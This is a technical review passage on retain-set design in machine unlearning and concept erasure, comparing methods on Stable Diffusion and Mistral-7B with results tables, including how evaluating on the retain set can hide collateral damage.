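AdvUnlearn's default retain set consists of COCO captions, and researchers also often calculate FID on COCO. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, AdvUnlearn kept a good FID on COCO but lost most of its score on neutralised prompts such as "a man". On harmless prompts from another benchmark, Six-CD, its CLIP score fell by 23.4 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for UCE.

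The preservation captions and the test captions both come from COCO, which helps to explain the gap. The preservation term trains the model to treat everyday captions as the original did, so a COCO test mostly checks whether that training worked. Training on a caption about a kitchen does little to preserve the model's ability to draw a portrait, and testing on similar captions won't show that this ability has been lost. FID is also calculated without the prompts, so it can miss the damage even where captions do mention people.

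Komaei Koma and colleagues didn't vary the retain set, so their results can't show that its contents caused the damage. The neutralised prompts are also the permitted requests closest to nudity, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts near the forbidden concept, so some loss on them would be likely with any retain set.

Ko and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, both as the retain set for three unlearning methods and as a test. ARC-easy consists of school science questions, and in MT-Bench a judge model grades conversations from 1 to 10.

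| Model | TruthfulQA (also the retain set) | ARC-easy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0% | 79.9% | 6.70 |
| LLMU | 60.7% | 69.2% | 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 58.1% | 72.5% | 5.49 |
| NPO with retain loss | 57.5% | 77.0% | 6.04 |

All three models improved on TruthfulQA and got worse on the other two tests. Ko and colleagues think this is probably because TruthfulQA was in the retain set. A developer who tested only on TruthfulQA would have concluded that unlearning had improved the models.

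### Nearby examples or varied ones

If the damage is concentrated in concepts close to the forbidden one, a developer with room for only a few hundred examples in the retain set might fill it with those concepts. Ko, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, using a small diffusion model that draws the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks. They removed one class using either a retain set drawn from the two most similar classes or one of the same size drawn from all the remaining classes.

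| Method and retain set | Remaining classes drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss, two nearest classes | 10.6% | 156.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss, all classes | 20.1% | 95.3 |
| Their method, two nearest classes | 23.9% | 94.3 |
| Their method, all classes | 67.5% | 10.5 |

Every version removed the target class completely. The score of 23.9 percent is close to the 22 percent (two out of nine) that a model would get if it had kept only the two listed classes. The published averages don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate the classes.

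This result seems to contradict the football-field experiment, where the unrelated scenes hardly needed protection. The erasure methods probably explain the difference. Ko, Li and colleagues used forms of gradient ascent, which damages distant abilities as well as close ones, whereas SPARE redirects a single concept and mostly harms concepts near it. The best retain set therefore depends on how far a method's damage spreads, which a developer can learn only by testing both near and distant concepts.

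The same researchers compared two kinds of training data for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one made from varied prompts and the other from uniform prompts. For the varied data, a language model wrote many different prompts involving nudity and then rewrote each one without it. The image model generated the forget set from the original prompts and the retain set from the rewritten ones. On new harmless prompts, the score for how well images matched their prompts was 0.352 for the original model, 0.351 after training with varied data and 0.320 after training with uniform data.

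The test prompts described different activities, settings and moods from the training prompts, which is evidence that protection can extend beyond the exact training prompts. But the same recipe produced both sets. The comparison also changed both the forget set and the retain set, so the retain set may not be the only cause of the improvement.

A narrow retain set may explain some of the strange pictures described earlier. SalUn, one of the methods that drew repetitive brick walls, takes its retained pictures from a single prompt. Ko, Li and colleagues noticed that it often produced similar men and wall backgrounds whatever the prompt, and they attribute this to the model overfitting to its few retained examples.

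More text of the same kind doesn't seem to help much. Ling and colleagues trained RA² with between 25 and 500 Wikipedia passages about unrelated subjects, repeating the smaller sets so that the total amount of training stayed the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6 percent with 500 passages and 56.0 percent with 25. Accuracy after a hazardous question was higher with 25 passages (51.8 against 41.8 percent), but the result was reversed on another test near the forbidden subject. Ling and colleagues don't report how much each model forgot, so weaker forgetting could account for some of the gain.

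Xu and colleagues changed how often training used each retained example instead of changing the examples. They ranked the retain set by distance from the forget set inside the model and gave each example a sampling weight of

w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank / (α · N))

where N is the size of the retain set, α is the share that gets extra weight and β sets how much. With 1,000 examples, α of 0.2 and β of 2, training would use the closest example about three times as often as a distant one. The 100th closest would appear twice as often, and everything beyond the 200th would get no bonus.

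The researchers added heavier sampling of neighbours to two versions of their method, which used different reinforcement learning algorithms. The score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version and from 65.3 to 71.1 in the other, with almost no change in forgetting. The original model scored 87.6, so each version recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost. The ranking barely changed during training, so a developer needs to calculate it only once, which keeps the added computation small.

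### Repairing the holes

Ko and colleagues also tried two ways to repair the knowledge holes their search had found, both using LLMU on Mistral-7B.

In one trial, the researchers trained the finished unlearned model further on the questions it had failed, using either ordinary loss or a KL term. A judge model again graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Harmful answers on the forget set | Grade near the forget set | Grade on repaired holes | New holes graded 1 |
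|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0% | 3.5 | About 1.1 | – |
| Repaired with ordinary loss | 10% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 65.5% |
| Repaired with KL term | 90% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 15.0% |

The repair brought the grade of answers near the forget set back to about the original model's 7.3. It also brought back harmful answers, particularly with the KL term, which rewards the model for behaving as the original did. A new search still found holes in both models. They were milder in the KL version, but that model had largely returned to its original behaviour.

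In the other trial, the researchers repeated the unlearning from the original model with a different retain set of the same size. This set contained 600 discovered holes, 100 questions near the forget set and 117 from TruthfulQA. They stopped each run when no harmful answers remained on the forget set, so removal did not weaken this time.

But the model still answered many questions badly, even among those listed. The average grade rose from 3.4 to 6.1 on the 100 nearby questions, but only from 1.1 to 2.2 on the 600 discovered holes. The model still failed 62 percent of those holes outright. A new search found further holes, and 87 percent of the answers to them got the lowest grade.

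Two more rounds of searching and retraining brought no steady progress. The share of worthless answers near the forget set went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. The retain set included the same 100 nearby questions each time, so in the second round the model must have failed many questions it had just trained on. LLMU's results vary a lot between runs, which may explain part of this swing.

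Ko and colleagues call this an "onion effect", in which new failures lie beneath the old ones. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The search keeps only failures, so finding more of them doesn't show that the total damage stayed the same. The retain set also never grew, because each round replaced most of the TruthfulQA questions and the earlier discoveries. They therefore didn't test a retain set that kept every failure found so far.

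### Why a growing list may never be complete

For projection methods, the list has a mathematical limit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each word with 768 numbers. Once the list contains 768 concepts whose embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the only edit that satisfies ΔC₀ = 0 is Δ = 0, so nothing can be erased. UCE can still make an edit because it penalises changes instead of forbidding them, but each addition to the list pulls the result back towards the original weights.

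Protecting each object on its own doesn't guarantee that a model will still draw objects correctly together. Several erasure methods left a model able to draw one object but much worse at drawing two. A list of 1,000 objects contains 499,500 possible pairs to protect, even without counting colours or positions.

Language models have no fixed number of facts to count, but the result by Dolgova and Stich suggests a similar conclusion. Even after training on the entire retain set, their classifier could misclassify a new example that overlapped with the forget set.

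An incomplete list of concepts to preserve can still be useful, because protecting one concept can also protect similar ones. Methods that choose their lists carefully provide some evidence of how well this works.

### Lists of chosen neighbours

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build a list for each forbidden concept. They search a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for names close in meaning, drop abstract or obscure ones, and rank the rest by visual similarity. Their method then edits the model's cross-attention matrices with

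P = (I − βP_F) + γP_N P_F

P_F picks out the part of a signal that belongs to the forbidden concept, and P_N picks out the part that belongs to neighbouring concepts. The formula subtracts the forbidden part, then adds back what it shares with the neighbours. Two more steps use the model's attention maps to find and erase remaining traces of the forbidden concept in the image.

The researchers tested two flowers and two dog breeds in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept, and the second is the corresponding percentage for the other flowers or breeds. The original model scored 100 on both. RECE is another method that edits the weights by formula.

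| Erased concept | Neighbour-aware | RECE | SLD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 0 / 82.1 | 0 / 64.9 | 0 / 81.6 | 0 / 61.6 | 4 / 58.7 |
| Camellia | 12 / 84.2 | 0 / 70.2 | 16 / 71.8 | 32 / 58.2 | 4 / 54.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 16 / 79.1 | 0 / 61.5 | 0 / 56.6 | 4 / 49.1 | 0 / 42.6 |
| Bluetick | 0 / 75.9 | 0 / 73.3 | 8 / 66.6 | 0 / 56.7 | 0 / 45.6 |

The neighbour-aware method preserved the most in every row, and its lead over UCE and MACE is too large to dismiss. Its advantage over the runner-up is less clear. It led by only 0.5 and 2.6 points in the two cases where it removed the concept completely, and its bigger leads came with the camellia and the retriever, which it had not fully erased.

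Flowers and dog breeds also tend to have their own Wikipedia pages, so some of the test concepts may have been on the neighbour list. If so, the scores partly measure how well the method protects the concepts on that list.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

Sun and colleagues tested a harder case, erasing up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one edit. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), multiplies W by a matrix that rotates all of the layer's signals together, instead of adding to W. In a small demonstration with the word "cat", halving the weights had little effect on the picture, but rotating the whole layer changed what the picture showed. Rotating each column of W separately ruined the image quality. The researchers conclude that direction carries a concept's meaning and that the angles between directions matter for quality.

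A rotation keeps those angles, but it can still move an unlisted concept's signal. OCE therefore has a preserved list too, made up of the words in 30,000 COCO captions and some neighbours of the erased concepts. The table shows the results of erasing 100 celebrities, with preservation measured by recognition of 100 others. SPEED is a projection method.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID, COCO prompts |
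|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.1 |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.9 |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.4 |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 |

UCE worked well with 10 celebrities, leaving 2.5 percent of the erased ones recognisable and 90.9 percent of the others. With 100, it failed both to erase the forbidden celebrities and to preserve the others. Sun and colleagues argue that matching every forbidden name exactly to its own replacement creates conflicting demands. OCE and SPEED avoided this collapse, so large-scale erasure doesn't have to ruin a model's ability to draw other people. OCE's edit took only 4.3 seconds.

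This protection is less certain for people who are not on any list. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the neighbours that OCE preserved included the 100 test celebrities. The SELECT experiment with celebrities tested preservation on the same people that the methods had protected.

One of OCE's comparisons suggests that a list's benefits can be specific to the kind of content it contains. The researchers replaced the COCO part of the list with a general penalty on changing the weights, much like the one in AEGIS. FID on COCO prompts worsened from 18.3 to 22.8, but recognition of the other celebrities barely changed, from 94.4 to 94.3 percent. Using a third of the captions gave nearly four fifths of the improvement in FID, so a sample can protect an average well without covering every case.

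### Preservation without a fixed list

AEGIS uses no retain data, so its results can't benefit from overlap between that data and the test. After it removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID rose only from 16.7 to 17.4 and the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.303. A version of AdvUnlearn that edited the same part of the model had an FID of 19.3 and a CLIP score of 0.290. This shows that a model can keep its general picture quality without retain data. UCE and AGE did slightly better than AEGIS on both measures, but they removed less nudity. Neither measure reveals much about damage to neighbouring concepts.

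Komaei Koma and colleagues put adversarial preservation through a more demanding test in their study of nudity removal. It blocked 93.0 percent of the nudity prompts, the same share as ESD, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

| Fall from the original model's score | ESD | Adversarial preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralised prompts | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| GenEval | 11.1% | 8.6% |

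The neutralised prompts came from the testers, not the method's developers, so this is better evidence of protection beyond a chosen list than most of the other results. But adversarial preservation did worse than ESD on T2I-CompBench++ prompts about the relative positions of objects, losing 40.4 percent to ESD's 26.3 percent. The original model was already poor at these prompts, so the percentages exaggerate small differences. The result still fits how the method works, because a search through single concepts cannot directly detect that the model can no longer put one object to the left of another.
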